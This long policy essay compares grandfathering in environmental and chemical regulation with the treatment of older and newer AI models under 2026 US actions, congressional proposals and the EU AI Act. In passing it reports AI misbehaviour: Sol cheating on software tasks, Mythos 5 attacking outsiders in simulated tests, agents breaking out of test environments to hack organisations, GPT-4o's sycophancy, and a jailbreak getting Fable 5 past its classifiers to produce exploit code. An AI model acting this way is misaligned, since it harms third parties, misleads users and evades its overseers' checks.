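Combined heat and power plants are one clearly cleaner product that the rule may have held back. They generate electricity and use the leftover heat, and modern gas-fired versions emit little even without extra controls. Swift, whose analysis Stavins cites, found that New Source Review still required owners to add equipment that cost more than $25,000 per ton of pollution removed, 25 to 75 times the cost of reducing pollution at existing sources. Swift could not fully separate the effect of stricter treatment for new plants from that of requiring a particular technology.

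### Why regulators are harder on new risks

Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argues that this pattern runs through American regulation. For old risks, Congress usually tells an agency to set standards, and people carry on as before until the agency has enough evidence to order a change. For new risks, Congress tends to require screening, in which nobody may sell the product until the agency approves it. Huber lists pesticides, industrial chemicals, food additives, and air and water pollution among the areas where the law treats new sources more strictly than old ones.

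An agency setting a standard has to show that a risk is serious, so uncertainty favours the product, but when the agency screens a product, the company has to show that it is safe, and uncertainty counts against it. The company also pays for the tests, so a safe pesticide that needs $20 million of testing will never reach the agency if its maker expects to earn only $19 million. Delay costs the maker of a new product money but saves money for the maker of an old one.

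Huber's best example is a policy proposed by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which he compares to the Delaney Clause. It would have barred employers from introducing a chemical that caused cancer in animals unless they proved that exposure to it was safe. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA had to show a significant risk, whereas the FDA could reject a new food additive without showing one. A year later the Court upheld a cotton dust limit that OSHA estimated would still leave 15 percent of textile workers with a lung disease, because a stricter limit might have threatened the industry.

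Huber thinks Congress accepts this double standard because it believes little is lost by keeping out new risks. The makers and users of an old product know what they are losing when a regulator restricts it, and they complain, but when a regulator refuses a new product, the people who would have benefited often never hear of it. This fits the EPA's treatment of pesticides, since citrus growers already relied on chlorobenzilate, while hop growers had never been able to use fosetyl-Al.

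But Huber relies mainly on statutes and court rulings, which show how the burden of proof differs, not how many people were harmed as a result. His example of a drawback is that some valuable drugs reached American patients years after they reached foreign ones. That example concerns people who went without treatment, and it doesn't show that a refusal led them to use something more dangerous. The studies of cars and power plants suggest that the harm from displacement varies a great deal from one product to another.

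### The case for grandfathering

There are good reasons to treat existing products more leniently. Adding pollution controls to an old plant often costs more than designing them into a new one, so the same money may remove more pollution if it is spent on new plants. Owners also invested under the earlier rules, and many people think it unfair to change them afterwards. Stavins accepts that both arguments have some force, but points out that the cost argument considers only the short term and leaves out the owner's incentive to keep the old plant running.

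He also gives political reasons for stricter rules on newcomers. These rules protect existing companies from competition, and environmental groups often welcome them as a sign of progress. They also let legislators place costs on factories that nobody has built yet instead of on current voters. Current voters can block such costs, as California car owners did in the 1960s when they organised and defeated a plan to make them fit pollution controls to the cars they already had.

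Grandfathering is easiest to defend if old products soon wear out, because the exemption then ends by itself. Congress expected this of power plants. In the 1970s people thought a coal plant would last about 30 years. At a hearing on New Source Review, Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 or so coal plants already more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years.

The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016) reports that by 2012, more than three-quarters of the country's coal-fired capacity had been in service for over 30 years, and almost a fifth for over 50. Bialek and her co-authors found that more than 40 percent of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still operating in 2018. Old plants could add scrubbers and stay open, but many had not. The National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006) reports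 that in 2004, 45 percent of the capacity of large coal units had no controls for either sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides.

The exemption was only one reason plants stayed in use so long. The 30-year estimate may have been too low from the start, and owners can replace worn parts for decades. But when Congress made the estimate, it did not fully consider that the exemption gave owners a reason to keep old plants. Stavins expects the problem to be worst where products last a long time, where new ones are much cleaner, or where old ones pollute more as they age.

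Governments can also deal with the old stock directly. In 1990 Congress created a sulfur dioxide trading scheme that required power plants to hold a permit for each ton they emitted. The scheme covered old plants as well as new ones, so the owner of a dirty old plant had a financial reason to clean it up or close it.

The assumption that old stock wears out fails when the exemption covers a design instead of a particular machine. An exempt car eventually wears out, and its manufacturer cannot replace it with another exempt one. A pesticide company can keep making an old product for as long as its registration lasts, even though farmers use up each batch within a season. Anyone who has downloaded an AI model can copy it indefinitely. Grandfathering a design can therefore increase the number of exempt products in use, while grandfathering individual cars or power plants can only slow their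 decline.

Industrial chemicals are a large-scale example. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but let roughly 62,000 existing chemicals stay in use without a systematic safety review. Huber wrote in 1983 that the EPA was supposed to screen new chemicals but only set standards for old ones. Companies could keep making the old chemicals for decades, so it was unrealistic to wait for them to go out of use. In 2016 Congress amended the Act to require the EPA to review existing chemicals, starting with those it considered highest priority. Companies can generally keep selling an existing chemical during its review, but they have to wait for the agency's decision on a new one.

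## US limits on releasing new AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted the newest AI models but not older ones, much as the EPA had done with pesticides. It forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release, and asked its competitor OpenAI to delay the public launch of three more. Neither action was a zero-tolerance rule, and none of the three main proposals to regulate frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by December is one. These events therefore show what can happen when a government treats old and new models differently, but not what happens under a zero-tolerance standard.

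### The June restrictions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners for defensive work. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous.

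Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

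On 26 June Lutnick allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reports that the company had also agreed to look for security risks in the models, notify the government of malicious activity and work with it on future releases.

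On 26 June, OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 series, made up of a flagship model called Sol and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. The government had asked the company, but not ordered it, to begin with a small group of trusted partners (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). Fortune (2026) attributed the request to concern in Washington about the hacking abilities of the latest models. OpenAI complied, but objected to making such requests routine because they kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. The public launch followed 13 days later, on 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). A White House official told Axios that the government had not given OpenAI permission, since the company did not need any (*Scoop*, 2026).

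### An export rule used as a recall

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The letter did not mention cybersecurity. It covered foreigners from every country, although the regulation concerns only certain countries, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain what military-intelligence use he had in mind.

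It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never the model's code or trained parameters. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote access to cloud software as outside the export rules. A bill to extend the rules to remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that the department did not have that power. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this, because the export rules do not treat compiled software as a release of its source code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct one from the other. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

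The letter named two models from one company and set no general standard that the department could apply to older models. The export regulations are also easier to use against new products than old ones, because they exempt software that is already widely available. If that exemption covers a model's parameters, the department could not use the regulations against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

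Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer the same way. No developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so testers would always find a reason to refuse a new one. A rule requiring such resistance would resemble the Delaney Clause, and if it applied only to new models, older ones with the same weakness would stay on sale.

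The government never adopted a zero-tolerance rule for jailbreaks. It let Fable 5 return with a classifier that did not stop every attempt, even though Anthropic still expected people to find more jailbreaks. A zero-tolerance rule would have kept Fable 5 off the market.

### What the older models could do

During the suspension, people could still use all of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The order imposed no new check on any of them. Anthropic tested whether other models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities.

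Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, the marginal risk, meaning the risk a new model adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools, was close to zero for the behaviour that prompted the order. In the formula used earlier for fosetyl-Al, r_new and r_old are then equal, and the change in risk caused by withdrawing Fable 5 is:

N × (s × r − r) = N × r × (s − 1)

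If everyone who wanted to misuse Fable 5 in this way switched to another model, s is 1 and the risk stays the same. If some of them gave up, the risk falls a little. On this evidence, the order may have achieved very little, but it did not make things worse, whereas the refusal of fosetyl-Al may have.

The order would have increased risk only if people turned to models that were more dangerous than Fable 5. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model, which suggests that the older models were more dangerous. But Fable 5 was also much more capable, so a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of requests would have exposed abilities that the older models lacked. Tests of a narrow jailbreak can't rule out that risk. This is the best argument for the government's caution, and a reason to worry more about a jailbreak of Fable 5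 than about the same jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

Under Anthropic's remedy, when the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, an older model that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. Opus 4.8 may refuse some of these requests, but Anthropic did not report how often. For the technique that alarmed the government, the classifier may therefore have done more to change which model answers than to change what users can obtain.

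The delay to GPT-5.6 Terra is closer to the fosetyl-Al case. OpenAI described Terra as about as capable as GPT-5.5 at half the price, and had given the whole GPT-5.6 series its strongest safeguards so far. So for 13 days, most users had GPT-5.5 but not a similar model that may have had better safeguards. The comparison is limited because OpenAI was describing its own products and also reported that Terra got much better at hacking when it had more time to reason. New models are also not safer in every way. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting.

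### Did users switch to older or foreign models?

OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, measures its traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Its June figures, which cover the weeks before and during the suspension, show rising use of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 just after the order.

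| Week in June | Total traffic, trillion tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic, trillion tokens | GLM's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% |

Fable 5 was unavailable from 16 to 22 June, so Anthropic's older models must have processed nearly all of its 5.7 trillion tokens that week. That is about a quarter more than in the week before Fable 5 came out. Some of the increase probably came from customers who had tried Fable 5 and then switched to an older Claude model, although total traffic on the platform grew even faster.

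Other users seem to have gone elsewhere. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7 percent share, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the week of 16–22 June, roughly a trillion more than it did. GLM gained 1.5 trillion. Even if GLM picked up every token Anthropic lost, about a third of its gain came from other sources. Anthropic's losses probably explain less of GLM's gain than that, because a popular new model would have drawn users that week anyway. OpenRouter's customers can also change models very easily, so these figures may exaggerate how much people switched overall.

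Other reports support a link between the order and the use of Chinese models, but none isolates the order's effect. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* describes a surge in June, when Anthropic suspended its models. But the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, one of its main examples, moved much of its work to GLM and Kimi because of rising fees, and some Chinese models cost as little as a twentieth of what Anthropic charged for Mythos. In late July, *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) also attributed the growing American use of Chinese models to price and efficiency. Demand for Chinese models on OpenRouter had overtaken demand for American models by the time Fortune (2026) reported on the order on 16 June, too soon for the suspension to explain much of the change.

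Foreign companies saw an opportunity. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 percent on the Monday after the order, and the company told customers that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment." Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing launched models that they presented as alternatives to Anthropic's (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). These launches don't show that anyone switched, and the substitutes may not have been as good. On a test of realistic remote work, Fable 5 completed 16.1 percent of projects to a professional standard, about twice as many as Opus 4.8, the next best model.

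There is reasonable evidence that some use shifted, mostly to older Claude models and perhaps to Chinese ones, but not that the replacements caused more harm. The suspension also lasted only 19 days. A company may wait for a suspended model to return, even with no clear end date, but it has more reason to rebuild its products around another supplier if it expects a permanent refusal. Hop growers, by contrast, had to plan for many seasons without fosetyl-Al.

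### The proposals before Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much a company would have to do before releasing a model, and therefore in how much they would favour older models.

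| Proposal | Before a new model's release | Models already released |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The developer of an advanced model needs approval | Approval at release comes too late for them, so control would depend on other powers |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No approval needed | In the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict them in an emergency |
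| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Liability for harm could apply whatever a model's age, but most measures start after 18 months |

Schiff's bill is the most likely to produce a split between old and new models. Suppose a company finishes a better model every four months. Without review, its customers use a model that is at most four months old. If approval takes six months, the newest model they can use is six to ten months old. The delay protects people if each new model is more dangerous than the last, and harms them if each is safer. A regulator can require approval and still accept small risks, as with ordinary pesticide registration, so the approval requirement is not in itself zero tolerance.

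The FRONTIER Act would treat old and new models more equally. As introduced in July, it would apply to any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or use inside the company after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. Since the power covers deployment, the Secretary could suspend a model that has been on sale for years. An order could not retrieve copies of an open-weight model from people who have downloaded them.

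This threshold is far from zero, and it would probably not have covered the evidence against Fable 5, which showed a few minor vulnerabilities that other models could also find. The bill's weakness is that it depends on somebody noticing the danger. The July version would require the largest developers to hire private auditors, who would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Smaller developers would have to report incidents, but no outsider would have a similar duty to report dangers from their models. Transformer reports that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator would have no fixed test to apply to a model, new or old, until it seemed dangerous enough to block.

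The SAFE AI Act draft could encourage companies to retire risky old models, but it could also keep them in use longer. Evaluators working inside a company could examine its existing models as well as those in development, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. That liability would give companies a reason to fix or retire risky old models, provided the law covers models released before it took effect. But a limit on how fast capabilities grow would apply only to new models and keep current ones in use longer. Most of the rules would also not begin for 18 months. Because companies release frontier models every few months, this wait would let several generations reach the market first and give companies a reason to release models before the deadline.

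None of these proposals would require the government to reject a model just because testers found some risk. They could create grandfathering, and the MONITOR Act and a limit on capabilities could also create displacement. But any advantage older models gained would come from delay or stricter treatment of new models, not from a zero-risk standard.

### Vetting models before release

Some policy groups want every frontier model to pass a mandatory safety review before release. Mike Sexton, of the think tank Third Way, complains that the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to decide, before a model's release, whether to block it. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, also objects that the government recalled Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. The evidence for this similarity is weak, because it compares how well the models write software, not how well they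 find ways to attack it. The complaint about procedure is more persuasive, because the government did not compare the two models before it acted and so could not know whether it was removing the more dangerous one.

At one point Sexton writes that vetting should ensure that models "cannot be used to cause catastrophic harm." Taken literally, that would be a zero-tolerance rule for catastrophes, since no test can prove that a capable model will never help someone cause one. The rest of the proposal is more moderate. The reviewer would stop models with "unacceptably high risks", decisions would be temporary and reversible where possible, and evaluations would continue after release. But if Congress wrote "cannot be used" into a statute, a court might hold an AI regulator to those words. In *Les v. Reilly*, the court held the EPA to the words of the Delaney Clause, although the agency thought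 the result unreasonable.

Continued testing after release would help most with the problem of older products, because models already on sale would still face scrutiny. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes this as a minimum requirement for any federal law, along with a clear procedure for restricting or pausing a model's deployment. It describes the June actions as a de facto licensing scheme.

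Whether that works in practice depends on the resources of the body that does the testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for the government, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million. A regulator without enough staff would probably review new models first, because their developers cannot sell them until it does, while the makers of old models lose nothing by waiting. The EPA fell behind on its legally required reviews of old pesticides in this way.

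### Regulating developers instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the rules to companies instead of individual models. Dean Ball later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They compare their approach to bank regulation, which covers the whole institution because its products change quickly and a failure in one part can make a safe product risky overnight.

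They mainly argue that lawmakers cannot easily define which models to cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used a threshold of 10^26 operations in training. Earlier that month, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini. Both could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding because they spent more time reasoning about each question, yet o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold. Companies also constantly change existing models by training them further or connecting them to other software, and it is hard to say when the result becomes a new model. A rule for new models gives companies a reason to describe major changes as minor updates, but a broader definition would also cover trivial changes.

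Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company would report regularly on dangerous abilities or behaviour in any model it is training, storing or deploying. It would also have to publish an up-to-date description of how each of its public models should behave. These duties would apply equally to old and new models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan write that the difference would have no legal significance. The company would make an extra disclosure before any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whether it involved a new model or a change to an existing one.

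This would treat old and new models alike under the duties Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, but not necessarily under others. They deliberately leave open what the government should require, from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants receive. Congress could use their $1 billion test to choose which companies to regulate, then require approval only for those companies' new models, leaving older ones with the same advantage as before. To prevent that, the law would need to apply the same safety test to every model a company offers and let the regulator withdraw the ones that fail.

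Their approach also separates large developers from everyone else. A company that spends $300 million a year would face none of these duties, even if its model were more dangerous than one that a larger competitor had to withdraw. A large developer could escape them by cutting its spending below the threshold, while people kept using its old models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit that they have no very good answer for regulating those. They suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, partly by using frontier models, which they expect to be especially useful for defence.

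## The EU AI Act's extra time for models already on the market

The American proposals to regulate frontier AI were still before Congress in December 2026, but the European Union already had a law that treats AI models differently by age. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers had to comply immediately for any model they put on the EU market from that date, but Article 111 gave them until 2 August 2027 for models already there. The Act therefore grandfathers older models for a limited time, but it does not apply zero tolerance to new ones, since it does not ban a model just for carrying some risk.

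### Two deadlines

A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the basic duties. The developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

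The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. They do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

Under Article 111, developers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 must "take the necessary steps in order to comply" by 2 August 2027. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*, the extra time is meant to let suppliers adapt their older models. A model released on 1 August 2025 therefore had two more years to comply than one released the next day, which had no grace period.

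The difference was smaller in practice, because the Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026. It also promised some leniency in the first year to companies that followed its code of practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the duties. If they had not yet put everything in place, it would assume they were acting in good faith. It offered particular consideration to companies that had never released a systemic-risk model before the cut-off, which helped newcomers rather than established firms. The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) reports that the Commission would supervise new models from August 2026 and older ones from August 2027, which gives older models a one-year advantage in enforcement.

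The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change these two dates. Both appear in the amended text of *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published after the amendment, still gives August 2027 as the deadline for older models.

The amendment did change the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses such as hiring. Article 111 treats these much more generously than general-purpose models. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect has to follow them only if its design later changes significantly. Old systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even without such a change, but other old systems have no deadline. The amendment moved the start of the rules for hiring tools from August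 2026 to December 2027, so hiring tools released in those 16 months can also qualify for the exemption.

Suppose that in November 2027 a company starts selling software that ranks job applicants. If it leaves the design alone, it stays outside the high-risk rules, while a competitor that launches a better-tested product two months later has to meet them. The first company also has a reason not to make major improvements, just as Detroit Edison had when new turbine blades threatened its power plant's exemption.

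### When an updated model counts as new

Developers often keep training a model after its release, so applying the August 2025 cut-off requires a rule for telling an update from a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) base this rule on the large pre-training run, in which a developer trains a model on a large amount of data to build its general abilities. The Commission treats everything the developer does to the model after that run starts as part of the same model's life. This includes changes made after release, however much extra training they involve.

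The rule is stricter for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) confirms that the threshold never applies to the original developer.

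For example, suppose a developer released model A in June 2025 after training it with 6 × 10^25 operations. In December 2026 it wants to offer something better. It could train A for another 3 × 10^25 operations, or start again and train model B from scratch with 9 × 10^25, the same total. For another company working on A, the threshold is:

6 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 2 × 10^25

| Choice in December 2026 | New model? | When the duties apply |
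|---|---|---|
| The developer trains A with 3 × 10^25 more operations | No | By 2 August 2027 |
| The developer trains B from scratch with 9 × 10^25 | Yes | At once, with notice to the Commission usually due before training starts |
| Another company trains A with 3 × 10^25 more operations | Yes | At once, though the documentation need only cover the changes |
| Another company trains A with 1 × 10^25 more operations | Normally no | That company has no duties as a provider, and A's developer keeps its own deadline |

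The developer gains about eight months by updating A. It could even sell the update under a new name, because the Commission's test depends on the pre-training run. Customers could then buy two products that took the same amount of computing to train and perhaps had similar abilities, but only B's developer would already have to assess and reduce its model's risks.

This is probably a weak reason to choose the update. A company that has released any other model since August 2025 must already have a copyright policy and, if that model poses systemic risk, procedures for managing that risk. The Commission allows companies to use one copyright policy for all their models and to reuse some of their risk procedures. The advantage also shrinks every month, because the developer must make the updated A comply by August 2027. If a new pre-training run would produce a much better product, eight months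 of lighter duties are unlikely to outweigh that.

The broad definition helps safety in one clear way, by letting a developer improve an old model's safeguards without losing the extra time. But the developer also keeps the extra time if the changes make the model more dangerous. This matters because further training after the first run can make a model much more capable, as OpenAI's reasoning models showed in 2024.

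The one-third test has a different weakness, because it measures the computing used to change a model rather than the effect of the change. A company could make a model much more dangerous with a small amount of well-chosen training and still fall below the threshold. The Commission calls the test only indicative, so it could still treat such a change as significant, but its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will not bring developers under the rules. The guidelines are also not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

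### What the Commission can do about existing models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, require them to reduce risks, and have a model recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers still apply after a model goes on sale. Developers must keep assessing and reducing systemic risk for as long as the model is in use, so they cannot rely on tests they did before release.

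The Commission can therefore act now on a model released between August 2025 and August 2026, even though the model came out before anyone could enforce the rules. Its powers over models released before August 2025 are less clear. It can hardly fine a developer for missing a deadline that is still months away. But the guidelines give August 2026 as the starting date for all of these powers, with no later date for older models. The Commission might argue that it can already evaluate or recall an old model that turns out to be dangerous, while the developer would cite the extra time in Article 111.

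The Commission has so far made more threats than orders. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

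By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments that summer and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the cases could open that month or in January. The main legal doubt is whether the Act, which exempts research, covers internal testing. The age of the models has not been an issue, so these cases may not test the Commission's power over older models.

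### Which duties open-source models escape

The Act has a separate exemption for open-source models. It depends on the licence and has no end date. Developers of these models do not have to keep technical documentation for regulators, prepare documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Commission reasons that publishing a model's parameters and design already makes it fairly transparent, but reveals little about the training data.

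Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model free of charge, which excludes models whose licences ban commercial use or require large companies to buy a separate licence. The developer must also publish the model's parameters and information about its design and how to use it.

The exemption covers paperwork for less powerful open models. Systemic-risk models don't qualify, however open their licence. The developer of an open model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the same duties as a company that keeps its model private, including testing the model for safety and continuing to reduce its risks after release.

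### Did the dates change what developers did?

The cut-off gave developers a reason to release models before 2 August 2025, and the 2027 deadline gives them a reason to keep selling old ones until then and retire them afterwards. The Commission's guidelines and Mayer Brown's review of the rules a year later contain no evidence of either effect. The guidelines came out two weeks before the cut-off, too early to record how developers responded.

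A useful study would check whether unusually many models reached the EU in July 2025, and whether companies kept old models available there for longer than in other countries. The cut-off probably had little effect on releases, because a company that missed it still had a year before it could face a fine. The effect on old models may be larger in 2027, when some developers may withdraw little-used models rather than document them. Users would then move from older models to newer ones that already have to meet the rules, which is the opposite of the shift in the Delaney paradox.

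### How the exemption differs from the pesticide case

The EU's legislators wrote the extra time for old models into the law, so anyone can see which models it covers and when it ends. The exemption for old pesticides arose instead from the EPA's practice. A written exemption is easier to criticise and to plan around, but an unwritten one could still follow it if, after August 2027, the Commission spends most of its time on the newest models and leaves the old ones alone.

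The most important difference is that the EU's extra time has an expiry date. The EPA had no firm deadline for dealing with old pesticides until the 1995 settlement. It later finished nearly all its reviews of old tolerances within the ten years Congress allowed, which suggests that a fixed deadline can work. But the EU has already postponed its high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late, and it published the postponement only nine days before many of the rules were due to take effect. It could also postpone the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models.

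Old models must eventually meet nearly the same standard as new ones. The Commission will not require developers to retrain an old model, or to remove what it learned from particular data, if doing so is impossible, if records of the training data are missing, or if recovering those records would be disproportionately difficult. Developers must disclose and justify these gaps in their copyright policy and training summary, so the concession seems to concern mainly data rather than dangerous abilities.

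In theory, old pesticides also had to meet the same standard as new ones, but the EPA was reluctant to take products away from farmers. The Commission has less reason to be reluctant, because a developer can usually comply by testing and documenting an old model and improving its safeguards. The decision would be hard if a developer could not make a popular old model acceptably safe. The Commission would then have to choose between recalling a product that many businesses depend on and tolerating a risk it would not accept in a new one, much as the EPA did with benomyl.

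## GPT-4o, Claude Mythos 5 and whether newer models are safer

The EU gives older models extra time to comply, and the US government has restricted only new ones. Keeping people on older models does harm only if those models are more dangerous than the new ones. The fungicides already used on hops were far more dangerous than fosetyl-Al, but the evidence on AI models is less consistent. OpenAI found that GPT-5 gave distressed users better replies than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. In simulated security tests, however, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders far more often than the older Claude Opus 4.8.

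### Why GPT-4o stayed available

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became the standard model in ChatGPT. It tended to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should not have. An update on 25 April 2025 made this much worse, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other checks on flattery. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before it released the update. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company gave more weight to good results from trials with users.

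When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to the old model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed the model again on 13 February 2026, saying only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

OpenAI had evidence that GPT-5 was safer. It reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke flattery fell from 14.5 percent for GPT-4o to under 6 percent for GPT-5. In October 2025, after updating GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, the company published a comparison of how the models replied to users in distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 replies from difficult conversations. OpenAI also used an automated test to compare the updated GPT-5 with the August version.

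| Subject of conversation | Replies graded by clinicians | Reduction in undesired replies, October GPT-5 against GPT-4o | Automated test: August GPT-5 replies that met OpenAI's standard | Automated test: October GPT-5 replies that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

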